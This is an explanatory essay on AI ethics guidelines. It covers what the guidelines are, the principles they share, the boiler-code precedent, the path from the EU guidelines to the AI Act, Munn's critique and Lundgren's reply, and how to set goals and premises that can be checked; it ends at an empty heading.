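# AI Ethics Guidelines: What They Can Achieve, What They Assume and How to Write Them

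## What AI ethics guidelines are and what they say

An AI ethics guideline is a document that sets out what people who develop, buy or use artificial intelligence (AI) morally ought to do. Since about 2016, governments, companies, universities and professional bodies have published hundreds of them, under names such as principles, charter, code of conduct, framework and declaration. Most are based on a list of principles, which are general values such as fairness or transparency, and devote anything from a phrase to a chapter to each. A few also set requirements, which are specific demands that a developer either meets or fails to meet.

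Mihály Héder's *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines* (2020) gives a working definition of these documents as texts written to direct practitioners and decision-makers in AI development projects on the moral side of their work. This excludes a forecast of how many jobs AI will replace, which directs nobody, and a manual on how to secure a server, which gives instructions but has no moral subject. Héder had developers in mind, but the definition easily extends to the many newer guidelines for people who only use AI at work, such as accountants.

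An AI ethics guideline has an addressee, the person or organisation whose conduct it is meant to direct. An academic theory doesn't need one, because it can be good even if nobody ever acts on it. A technical standard also has addressees, but it specifies something that an outsider can measure. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, works on both guidelines and standards. In its guideline, the IEEE demands that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable", and it planned a related standard, P7001, as a measurable and certifiable specification of transparency.

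A law binds people even if they never agreed to it, and a state can punish them for breaking it. Guidelines are a form of soft law, meaning published norms that carry no legal penalty by themselves. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to follow stated practices that it has no legal duty to follow. The promise covers the company's own conduct, whereas guidelines are often written for others to follow.

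These categories overlap. The sentences in Google's AI principles begin with "We will", so they are both instructions to Google's employees and a promise to the public. The European Commission expected to use its expert group's guidelines as input for legislation. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) sorts 200 documents under a definition that is looser than Héder's and also includes practical tools and some laws. In 56% of the documents the issuers only recommend conduct to others, 24% are self-regulation or voluntary commitments, and 20% propose state regulation. Of all the documents, 98% contain soft law and 4.5% propose binding rules (a few do both).

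### Seven documents from 2016 to 2019

Biotechnology, nanotechnology and information technology all had their own ethics literature before AI did. AI guidelines then multiplied quickly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, of which 88% appeared after 2016. Of the 200 documents in the sample of Corrêa and colleagues, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. The rise is more certain than the fall after 2019, because the sample came largely from two public inventories and newer documents may have been harder to find.

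Several events may have drawn attention to AI ethics. Corrêa and colleagues point to a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke over the use of personal data in political advertising. Héder notes that computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but this didn't prompt a wave of guidelines at the time. He suspects the guidelines came later because AI now acts with more autonomy and is present in everyday life.

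Héder closely examines seven documents, which he chose for their likely reach. The earliest is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the Executive Office of the US President with recommendations for federal agencies. Google published its principles in 2018 to govern its own work on AI, and Microsoft's 2019 list also covers its own conduct. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) for those who develop, deploy or use AI, and asked for public comments during the process. IEEE issued *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) for the engineers and companies that create and operate autonomous systems.

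The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first version of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in May 2019 to guide policymakers and the organisations that build and run AI. The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and in June 2019 the leaders of the G20 welcomed principles drawn from it.

The seventh document, the *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and is for those who research, use and govern AI. According to *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a study of Chinese academic writing, it came from the private sector with government endorsement. The government had a separate document, the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI*, which Chinese scholars know better. Héder's reading of the Beijing text as the position of the Chinese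 state therefore needs correcting.

The seven guidelines vary widely in length and scope. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, counted 108,092 words in the IEEE document and 75 in Microsoft's. In his table of the ethical issues each guideline covers, the IEEE document covers 18 and Microsoft's covers six. Microsoft's averages about a dozen words per issue, so an issue can count as covered even if a guideline says very little about it.

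### Shared words

Jobin and colleagues sorted the recurring values in their 84 documents into eleven principles. Two of these, non-maleficence (not doing harm) and beneficence (doing good), take their names from medical ethics.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, accessibility, redress |
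| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | none |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | none |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

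No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the first five each appear in more than half. Other researchers found much the same principles to be the most common. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in 17 of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed. Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 principles in 200 documents. Their top five differs from earlier ones mainly by including reliability and safety.

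The guidelines do agree, but only on vocabulary. The numbers depend a good deal on which documents the researchers chose and how they sorted the principles. Corrêa and colleagues merged beneficence with non-maleficence, which Jobin and colleagues kept apart, and listed labour rights, children's rights, intellectual property and truthfulness separately, so the increase from 11 principles to 17 is not evidence that guidelines became richer. Privacy appears in 56% of Jobin and colleagues' documents and 81% of Hagendorff's, probably because Hagendorff picked comprehensive guidelines with international influence while Jobin and colleagues sampled more widely. It is safe to conclude that most guidelines mention privacy, but the exact percentage means little.

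The documents in these samples are not all independent of each other, since Hagendorff's 21 include two editions of *Ethically Aligned Design* and three annual reports from one research institute, AI Now. Rich countries also dominate the samples. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country issued one on its own. Corrêa and colleagues more than doubled the sample and searched in five languages, but still found only one African document. They attribute this partly to their method, because a search for "guidelines" misses African debate on AI ethics in academic papers and data protection laws.

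A larger difficulty is that people use the same word for different demands. Almost everyone asks for transparency, but the documents differ on whether developers should disclose source code, the use of data, the limits of a system or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tend to want audits, while companies tend to propose technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents variously name developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry" as responsible, and that there is some disagreement over whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

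Corrêa and colleagues give clearer examples of documents that endorse the same principle but mean different things by it. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, ties fairness to AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all, while for New Zealand's AI Forum fairness means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A company could meet the New Zealand definition without providing opportunities to anyone. Documents counted as supporting privacy also differ. A Chinese white paper from 2018 allows for AI that gathers more information about people than they consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper calls for public education so that people can give real consent.

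Principles can also conflict. Removing bias from a system may require larger and more varied data about people, while protecting privacy means giving those people more power to withhold it. Knowing that many guidelines include both fairness and privacy doesn't settle which should take priority. Jobin and colleagues found the guidelines themselves unclear about how to prioritize principles and who should oversee compliance.

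Such counts also cannot establish that anyone behaved differently. Only 2% of the documents in Corrêa and colleagues' sample offer practical ways to apply their principles, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or a method for reducing bias in a model. The rest may have changed conduct in some other way, but evidence for that has to come from what developers and companies did.

### What the guidelines leave out

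Hagendorff also looked for subjects that the 21 guidelines omit or rarely discuss. Only one, an AI Now report, deals with what he calls hidden costs: energy use, the mining of raw materials, and the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content. Hardly any discuss automated propaganda and other political abuse. Only the Montréal Declaration, from a Canadian university, discusses democratic control of AI, and none mentions the influence of industry funding on research.

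He also claims that no guideline in the set discusses existential threats from AI, but the Asilomar AI Principles, a short 2017 list that he included, call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. Still, the subject was marginal. Corrêa and colleagues classed about 2% of their documents as mainly concerned with long-term risks, though another 52% combine long-term and present ones.

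Hagendorff explains the pattern by arguing that guideline authors favour problems with a technical fix. Engineers can write software that measures bias or protects personal data, and companies already offer such tools, but no software can settle who should control AI or bear its burdens. The explanation fits fairness and privacy well but accountability less well, because that principle is just as popular even though Jobin and colleagues found that the documents rarely define it.

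Newer evidence on work, one of the neglected subjects, is mixed. *Governing AI in the World of Work*, a review of 245 guidelines by the economist Daniel Samaan and co-authors, found that most raise concerns about labour, although work does not form a distinct theme. More than 60% of the guidelines discuss AI in the context of work, but fewer than 20% mention the International Labour Organization (ILO) or its standards, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). In the ILO working paper behind that article, Samaan and Jordi Agustí-Panareda also see no clear equivalent in AI ethics for the right to collective bargaining. Both work for the ILO and have a stake in its standards, but whether a guideline mentions the ILO is a matter of fact.

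### Guidelines in 2026

Governments and companies still write guidelines for everyone. CADE's *Egypt publishes national guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI* (2026) reports that Egypt published guidelines for its public and private sectors in March 2026. Microsoft drafted a code in 2026, and US industry has one from the same year. But many recent texts are for a much narrower readership than the documents of 2019. WHO (2026) issued recommendations on health research that involves AI, and British advertisers received a voluntary guide to generative AI, which produces text and images. Their trade body, the IPA, welcomed the guide.

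Some professional bodies now base their AI guidance on duties their members already have. CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a consultation draft, reminds accountants of their existing ethical obligations when they develop or use AI tools. Seven UK bodies took the same approach to tax work, according to ICAEW's *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation bodies publish guidance on using AI* (2026). They explain how AI tools might be useful in tax, then identify risks and safeguards under each of the profession's established principles.

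Revising guidelines has also become more common. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) reached a fourth version in October, with separate recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders. The Star's *Brunei ramps up efforts to ensure ethical AI practices* (2026) describes the second edition of Brunei's guidelines, which covers the risks of generative AI. The British government has reissued its 2016 data ethics framework to include AI and, according to Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), added a self-assessment tool for public-sector teams. These are only examples, and narrower or more recent guidelines are not necessarily more effective.

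Héder examines the effectiveness of guidelines under an unusual assumption, that their readers want to do the right thing and will spend money and effort on it. He argues that a good guideline is hard to write even for such readers. He thinks much depends on premises that the writers leave unstated. Anyone who has to write or judge a guideline therefore needs to know what guidelines can achieve, what they assume, and how best to write them.

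## Choosing a goal that a guideline can reach

The IEEE says it wrote *Ethically Aligned Design* because intelligent systems should "remain human-centric, serving humanity's values and ethical principles". Nobody could check five years later whether the document had achieved this. In six of the seven guidelines he studied, Héder found similar reasoning that AI will transform society for better or worse, so someone must guide it now (Microsoft's gives no reasons). This argument explains why people write guidelines, but it doesn't establish what a particular guideline should accomplish.

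### Five narrower goals

A guideline project consists of commissioning, drafting, publishing, applying and revising a guideline. It can have several goals narrower than guiding the future of AI.

One goal is to help people who already want to act well, the readers Héder has in mind. The guideline succeeds if developers who use it make better decisions than they would have without it. There is little evidence that this happens. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, cites an experiment in which researchers told software developers and students to consider their profession's code of ethics, and saw no difference from a control group. The experiment tested only one code, so a more detailed guideline might do better.

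A guideline can also give a field shared terms. It succeeds at this if other people adopt its definitions and mean the same thing by them. Héder's example is the OECD's Frascati Manual, which defines what counts as research and development in official statistics. He attributes its success to a narrow scope and broad international acceptance. The OECD has done something similar with its definition of an AI system, which EU legislators followed closely in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Popularizing a word like "fairness" is a lesser success, because documents that share the word often require different things.

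Some projects aim to supply material for standards and law. They succeed if a standards body or legislature adopts a specific demand, which anyone can check by comparing the texts. The evidence is better for this goal than for the others. The IEEE published its planned transparency standard, P7001, and the EU's guidelines contributed to the AI Act.

Employees, customers and journalists can use a guideline to criticize its publisher, but only if they can point to a sentence and show that the publisher broke or abandoned it. In February 2025, Google removed from its 2018 AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Because the promise was specific, critics could identify exactly what Google had dropped, though they could not make Google restore it.

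Finally, a publisher may want a better reputation. It succeeds if customers, recruits or regulators think more highly of it, even if nobody builds AI any differently. Munn argues that companies benefit this way, but he relies on other critics and doesn't measure anyone's opinion.

A document can serve more than one of these goals, but the goals sometimes conflict. For example, a company that mainly wants a good reputation has a reason to avoid the specific statements that critics need. Reducing harm is not on the list because a guideline can do it only indirectly, through people who follow it or a law based on it. The best-known case in which engineers' rules did reduce harm involved much more than a guideline.

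### The American boiler code

Héder's example of clear success is the US code for steam boilers. In his account, an engineering association devised the rules in 1884 and a legislature enacted them in full detail in 1907, so the engineers could retire reasonably believing they had saved thousands of lives. He is right about the danger of boilers, but the rules enacted in 1907 were not those of 1884.

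In April 1865, three boilers exploded on the steamship *Sultana* on the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Smaller explosions were routine. For 1880, ASME counts 159 in the United States, while Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, gives an insurer's figures of 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in ASME's first decade. About 100,000 were in service by 1890, so roughly one boiler in 500 exploded each year. Users were also running them harder, and the typical pressure rating rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

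According to ASME's *Engineering History*, the society established a code for testing boilers in 1884. The code gave engineers a uniform way to run a test but did not tell manufacturers how to build a safe boiler, and explosions continued. On March 10, 1905, a boiler at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded, killing 58 people and injuring 117. *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), a contractor's blog post, quotes a manager at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, who saw no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". If he was right, appealing to the owner's conscience would not have prevented the accident, but a rule about construction might have.

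Massachusetts then got a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, though ASME's two histories differ on whether the state or the society set it up. The contractor's post dates the state's boiler act to 1907, ASME says the board published its rules in 1908, and the state archives hold *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908). Héder's date of 1907 is therefore defensible as the year legislation began. The board's first document was only about three pages long. It limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and covered parts such as plugs and rivets.

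The full code came later, from a committee that ASME formed in 1911. According to ASME, the committee's chairman, John A. Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. The code appeared in 1915 and ran to 114 small pages. ASME says that 49 US states and every Canadian province have since adopted parts of it by law. So a state made short rules, the profession expanded them, and other states then enacted the result. Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules* still lets the board either write its own rules or adopt those of a recognised engineering organisation, and for power boilers the board now adopts ASME's.

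The code also needed people to enforce it. In 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose aims were "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". In *NB-132*, its model rules for places without boiler laws, the Board says that safety guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law". Inspectors could be expected to hold this view, but the history of the 1884 code supports it.

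It is hard to say how many lives the code saved. ASME calls the safety record of boilers built to the code outstanding but gives no counts from before and after, and Héder says "thousands" without giving figures. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of steamboats, found that a federal law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first, but that one of 1838 had not, and that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile throughout. Federal research on boiler technology may have contributed more than the regulations. The later factory code very probably saved lives, since it dealt with known physical causes, but some of the improvement would have come anyway.

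The goal was reachable because anyone could count explosions, and their causes were physical, so an inspector could measure pressure and examine rivets. The rules also covered one kind of object, made by manufacturers who helped to write the code, and states then compelled everyone else to follow it. Most publishers of AI ethics guidelines are closer to ASME's position in 1884. They can offer the field a common method, but they can't make anyone use it.

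### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

A recent EU guideline did lead to a law. The expert group's 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, attaches extensive duties to "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications, and requires some other systems to be identified as AI. It adds few or no rules for most of the rest. The table compares the group's requirements with the Act.

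| Requirement in 2019 | Binding duties in the AI Act | Still voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems; ban on harmful manipulation | Oversight of other systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | The same for most other systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and management of data for high-risk systems (older law already protects privacy) | Privacy measures beyond existing law |
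| Transparency | Instructions and logs for high-risk systems; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Explanations in most other cases |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data and accessibility of high-risk systems; ban on social scoring | Diverse development teams, public participation in design |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little, mainly a record of energy use for general-purpose models | Nearly everything else |
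| Accountability | Risk management, documentation and incident reports for high-risk systems | The same for most other systems |

Six of the seven requirements thus have substantial counterparts in law, but mostly for high-risk systems. For other systems, the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct and names the EU's ethics guidelines as one possible basis for them.

Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, and the ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect in December 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began to enforce the Act and its new transparency rules on August 2, 2026. But in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital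 Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties, which make up most of the table, will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards serve the same purpose as pressure limits did for boilers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published just one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time.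 The law will fully apply nine years after the guidelines appeared.

The guidelines may have contributed to the law, but it also had other sources. When the Commission proposed possible legal requirements in a 2020 white paper, it said that it had taken the group's guidelines into account, and the Act's preamble lists the seven principles. However, the European Parliament had asked for legislation on robotics in 2017, before the Commission appointed the group. The Act also takes its structure of risk assessment, standards and conformity checks from EU product safety law, and legislators added its chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations.

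The EU would probably have passed some law on AI without the guidelines, but they seem to have influenced which duties the law contains. That is enough to count as success for a project that aims to supply material for legislation. However, the Commission both appointed the group and drafted the law, so a publisher without such a connection should expect less influence.

### Munn's charge and Lundgren's reply

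Luke Munn, who studies technology and culture at Western Sydney University, argues that AI ethics principles are useless because they do not meaningfully reduce the racial, social and environmental damage that AI causes. He considers them meaningless, isolated from how the industry works, and lacking enforcement. The philosopher Björn Lundgren replied that Munn picks out bad guidelines and draws the wrong conclusion from them. Lundgren considers guidelines a young method with fixable problems.

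Munn argues that principles are meaningless, citing the Montréal Declaration's aim of promoting the well-being of all sentient creatures. Information technology helps many people flourish, but its emissions harm other creatures, and the principle doesn't settle what to do about that. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. Companies can define words like "well-being" and "sustainability" to suit products they have already decided to build.

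Lundgren accepts that general principles give too little guidance on their own. But people who disagree about the definition of privacy still agree on many examples of it. A guideline can build on existing data protection law, adopt the strictest reading, or require developers to choose a definition, apply it and publish it. He also thinks some vagueness is unavoidable. If a trait is more common in one group than another and no system can predict it perfectly, certain sensible measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, so someone has to choose between them for each use. He points to a guideline with more than 70 requirements. One requires developers to balance explainability against performance, and suggests that explainability matters more in policing than in health care.

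Lundgren is right that guidelines can be specific, but Munn's criticism holds for most existing ones, since very few offer practical ways to apply their principles. Letting developers pick their own definition also raises Munn's worry that they will pick a convenient one, although outsiders can at least object if the developers publish it.

Munn argues that guidelines are isolated because the industry and education system around them largely ignore ethics. He cites a survey in which 60% of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley reported unwanted sexual advances, and a study of 12 Australian university curricula that taught professionalism but neglected the wider good of society. Lundgren answers that guidelines can address culture too. Some include instructions for companies to establish a culture that promotes ethical behaviour and to involve affected workers and a diverse public.

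This is the weakest of Lundgren's replies, because the companies with the worst culture are the least likely to follow such an instruction. He admits that it would not fully solve the problem. Munn's evidence is indirect, however. Sexual harassment is a serious wrong, but we can't infer from its prevalence how engineers would treat a requirement to test for bias.

Munn notes that violating a principle carries no penalty. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to veto them. Munn adds that companies use ethics to delay binding law. Lundgren agrees that guidelines have no force on their own but considers enforcement a separate task. Legislators can give guidelines a role in law, or a company can publicly bind itself to a guideline and become liable if it doesn't comply. He compares this to the CE mark, which manufacturers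 use to declare that a product meets EU rules. The comparison partly supports Munn, since the CE mark gets its force from laws that punish false declarations.

Munn's alternatives are to consult the groups that AI harms most, and to do narrower work such as auditing systems and documenting where training data came from. Lundgren objects that guidelines already ask for all this, and that transparency is the principle they most often include. This is a fair point about originality, but it doesn't answer Munn's complaint that such requests go unheeded. The two disagree less than the title of Munn's paper suggests, since both want specific, enforced demands and differ mainly on whether guidelines help to achieve them.

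How much Munn's objections matter depends on the goal. They are decisive if the goal is to reduce harm through a list of principles alone. They matter less if the guideline is for willing readers, who don't need penalties but do need clear instructions and an employer who gives them time to follow them. A shared vocabulary doesn't need enforcement either, though it would fail if its terms were undefined. If the guideline is meant as material for law, legislators can add enforcement later, but the text has to be precise enough for them to use and should speed up legislation rather than delay it. Outside critics can manage without formal penalties as long as the text is specific and they can find out what the company did. Munn's objections don't count against the goal of publishers who only want a better reputation, since vague principles without enforcement suit them well. This is a good reason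 for everyone else to distrust that goal.

### What a guideline can cost

A guideline can also do harm. Héder names several drawbacks of regulating technology, and found no obvious reference to them in the seven documents he examined. If AI drives more safely or reads X-rays more accurately than people, rules that delay it could lead to avoidable deaths. Compliance can be too expensive for new firms and keep them out of the market. Established firms can also capture the rules, shaping them to hold back competitors. And a state or company can use a guideline as an easy way to look virtuous.

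Héder uses "guideline" and "regulation" almost interchangeably, but the two carry different risks. Delay, barriers to entry and capture are serious only when a law, a contract or a powerful customer requires people to comply. The problem of organizations looking virtuous with little effort is worst when compliance is voluntary. A writer who makes a guideline more binding therefore trades one kind of problem for another, and should know which kind the project risks.

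Opponents of the boiler code raised such objections. Some manufacturers resisted limits on pressure, and in 1914 John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler manufacturing, accused ASME of underhand dealings and of trying to sabotage his company. Parker had an obvious interest, but suspicion of capture wasn't absurd, because Edward D. Meier, who had proposed the code, was president of both ASME and a boiler company. The committee responded by including users and government agencies alongside manufacturers, and Héder judges that the code did not seriously hinder progress.

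Munn also thinks that the money and expertise that go into principles would do more good elsewhere, for example in auditing. He assumes that the budget is fixed and would otherwise go to better things. This may be true inside one company with a small ethics team, but he offers no figures showing that it holds for the field as a whole.

### How to state a goal so that failure would be visible

Suppose an association of 40 hospitals wants a guideline to "promote transparent AI in medicine". No result could show that the guideline had failed. The association could choose a better goal as follows.

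1. Describe the present situation with a figure. The association might find that six of its hospitals tell patients in writing when software has helped to read a scan.
2. Pick one main goal and name the people who would have to act differently. Here the goal is to help willing readers, and those people are the heads of the radiology departments.
3. State what an outsider would see if the guideline worked, and by when. For instance, at least 30 of the 40 hospitals give patients this notice by the end of 2028.
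4. Estimate what would happen without the guideline. If four more hospitals a year were adopting notices anyway, there would be 14 by the end of 2028, and the guideline could not take credit for those.
5. List what the guideline depends on but cannot provide, such as staff time or a change in the law, and get someone to agree to provide it. If nobody will, choose a smaller goal.
6. Write down the costs to watch and the point at which they would be too high. The association might decide to suspend the guideline if small hospitals give up useful software because of the paperwork.
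7. Publish the target together with the name of someone outside the drafting group who will check it, and say in advance whether the association will revise or withdraw the guideline if fewer than 30 hospitals comply.

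## Checking the assumptions the guideline depends on

The association of 40 hospitals could choose the right goal and still not reach it, because its heads of radiology might have no time to write notices or new software might make the notices out of date. A guideline's premises are what must be true for it to reach its goal, whether or not the document mentions them. A drafter can check most of them before publication, and several look doubtful for AI.

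### Control, and why AI strains it

Héder thinks guidelines for any technology rest on three beliefs: technology plays an enormous part in people's lives, its effects are not always good, and people can control it. He considers all three beyond debate for technology in general, but AI makes it harder to believe that people can control it.

The owner of a boiler kept control by limiting the pressure, but people buy a self-driving car so that they no longer have to control it. Prescribing every manoeuvre would defeat the purpose of using AI, so the developer leaves those decisions to the system. The developer also wants to prevent bad outcomes but cannot list them all in advance, because the car will meet situations nobody thought of and people will recognise some outcomes as unwanted only after they happen. Guideline writers are a further step away, since they guide the developers who then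 guide the system. Héder calls this arrangement double indirection.

The tension Héder finds almost paradoxical is milder than it sounds, because people often delegate decisions while keeping control of the conditions. A hospital decides who may operate and on whom, but leaves the surgeon to decide where to make each cut. A city can likewise restrict driverless cars to certain streets. The tension is also weaker for systems with little autonomy, such as the traditional chess programs Héder mentions. Control is in doubt when an operator cannot stop a system, narrow its task or reverse its results. A guideline for such a system should require those abilities before the system is used, or advise against using it.

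### Foreseeing the effects

Anyone who lists the risks of AI assumes that they know roughly what those risks are. The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why knowing a technology's risks in time is difficult, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, millions of people already drove by the time scientists discovered, in the 1950s, that car exhaust caused the smog in Los Angeles.

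Many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after wide deployment, according to a legal study cited in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises regulators for treating each risk as a property of one system so that they can list the harms beforehand. Some harms depend on how many organisations use the same system. A tool that misses a rare tumour may do little damage in one hospital, but if every hospital uses it, a patient who asks for a second opinion will get the same wrong answer.

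Héder makes the stronger claim that studies of past debates, over child labour and over boilers and other risky technologies, "invariably" show that the feared problems differed from those that occurred. He considers whether caution prevented the feared harms, but thinks the difference is usually too large for caution to explain. He concludes that regulators mostly don't know which problems will arise.

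"Invariably" is too strong, because the boiler engineers were right to fear explosions, which were already killing people. Héder also relies on Johnson and Covello's *The Social and Cultural Construction of Risk* (1987), a collection about how societies choose which risks to worry about. Some of its cases are not forecasts about new technology. At Love Canal, in New York State, residents argued about chemical waste that was already in the ground. Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current fits Héder's claim better, since Edison warned that it was deadly and it became the normal way to supply electricity.

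Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than its opponents expected in the 1970s, which also seems to support Héder. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this record largely to layers of safety equipment and a general agreement that the risk needed strict control. Héder plays down this explanation, in which people's fear of the technology helped to prevent the harm.

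A count of past warnings suggests that people are often right about danger. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of them valid, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised institutions were right more often than those from government agents or campaigners. The amount of news coverage a warning received made no difference to whether it was right.

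In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four, including the sweetener saccharin, in which authorities had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. The number is small partly because they didn't count scares that no authority acted on, or the roughly one-third of cases that scientists have yet to settle. Mazur's 13 mistaken warnings out of 31 are probably a better guide to how often fears are wrong. Neither count includes harms that nobody predicted, so a drafter should take warnings seriously without assuming that they cover every harm.

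It helps to ask how a harm would come about. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed risks best when they understood the mechanism, even if the technology was new. For example, a new factory process may emit pollutants whose effects chemists already know. Harms are harder to foresee when the mechanism is new or when they depend on how people respond to the technology. The article also argues that the label "AI" hinders control because it is so loosely defined that it covers activities with very different risks.

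A guideline about "AI" in general requires too much foresight. Writing one for software that ranks job applicants requires less, because discrimination in hiring is an old problem and people know how to look for it. It is much harder to predict how ten years of talking to a chatbot will affect a lonely person.

Héder's own view of the future shows how hard forecasting is. In 2020 he complained that guideline writers had not considered that AI might disappoint. If it did, he wrote, the society-wide change they were preparing for could be generations away, while more mundane abuses got too little attention. Six years later, more than a billion people use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

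"Generations away" now looks clearly wrong, even though AI has not transformed everything. The guideline writers who expected rapid change were closer on timing, but they predicted its form less well. For instance, EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were already negotiating the AI Act.

Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, so a guideline should depend on them as little as possible. A requirement to tell patients that software helped to read their scan makes sense whether AI improves quickly or stalls. But a requirement that a radiologist re-read every scan depends on an assumption about how accurate the software will be, so it should come with a date for checking that assumption.

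Drafters can also improve their foresight. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes anticipatory governance, which uses trend analysis, scenarios and a systematic search for early signs of change. The paper used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds and can revise its answers. Such exercises help drafters identify more risks, but not all of them. If incidents the guideline doesn't cover keep happening, the drafters have missed too much and should revise it.

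### Having time to shape the technology

The EU's expert group wrote in 2019 that there was "an important window of opportunity" to shape AI. Guideline writers have to assume that it isn't too late. History gives this assumption some support. Regulators largely succeeded in cleaning up cars, even though millions of dirty ones were already on the road. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that advocates of control often lose at first, then win as the harm grows and solutions become cheaper. Late control only works, however, if the damage is reversible.

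The counterargument is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that companies and users come to depend on a technology and then resist changes to it. A hospital that no longer trains its staff to work without one supplier's software cannot easily stop using it, even if it discovers a serious flaw.

Some guideline writers make a different mistake and treat AI as unstoppable. *What is AI Ethics?* (Alpsancar, 2023) discusses a study by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, who found a common assumption in prominent AI ethics statements that AI is inevitable and society can only choose between letting it spread unregulated and steering it ethically. Drafters who assume this may explain how to use a system well without asking whether to use it at all.

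*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keep regulation flexible enough to adapt quickly, or try to predict possible futures as early as possible. Collingridge's own remedies, which Genus and Stirling collect, rely less on prediction. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that still perform acceptably when people have made mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

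For a hospital, this could mean short contracts, records it can move to another supplier, and staff who can still read scans unaided. The drafter should list the decisions still open and when each will close. If the hospitals have just signed five-year contracts, the guideline is too late to affect them and should address their renewal. A guideline is easier to revise than a law, but only if someone is responsible for revising it.

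### What medicine has and AI development lacks

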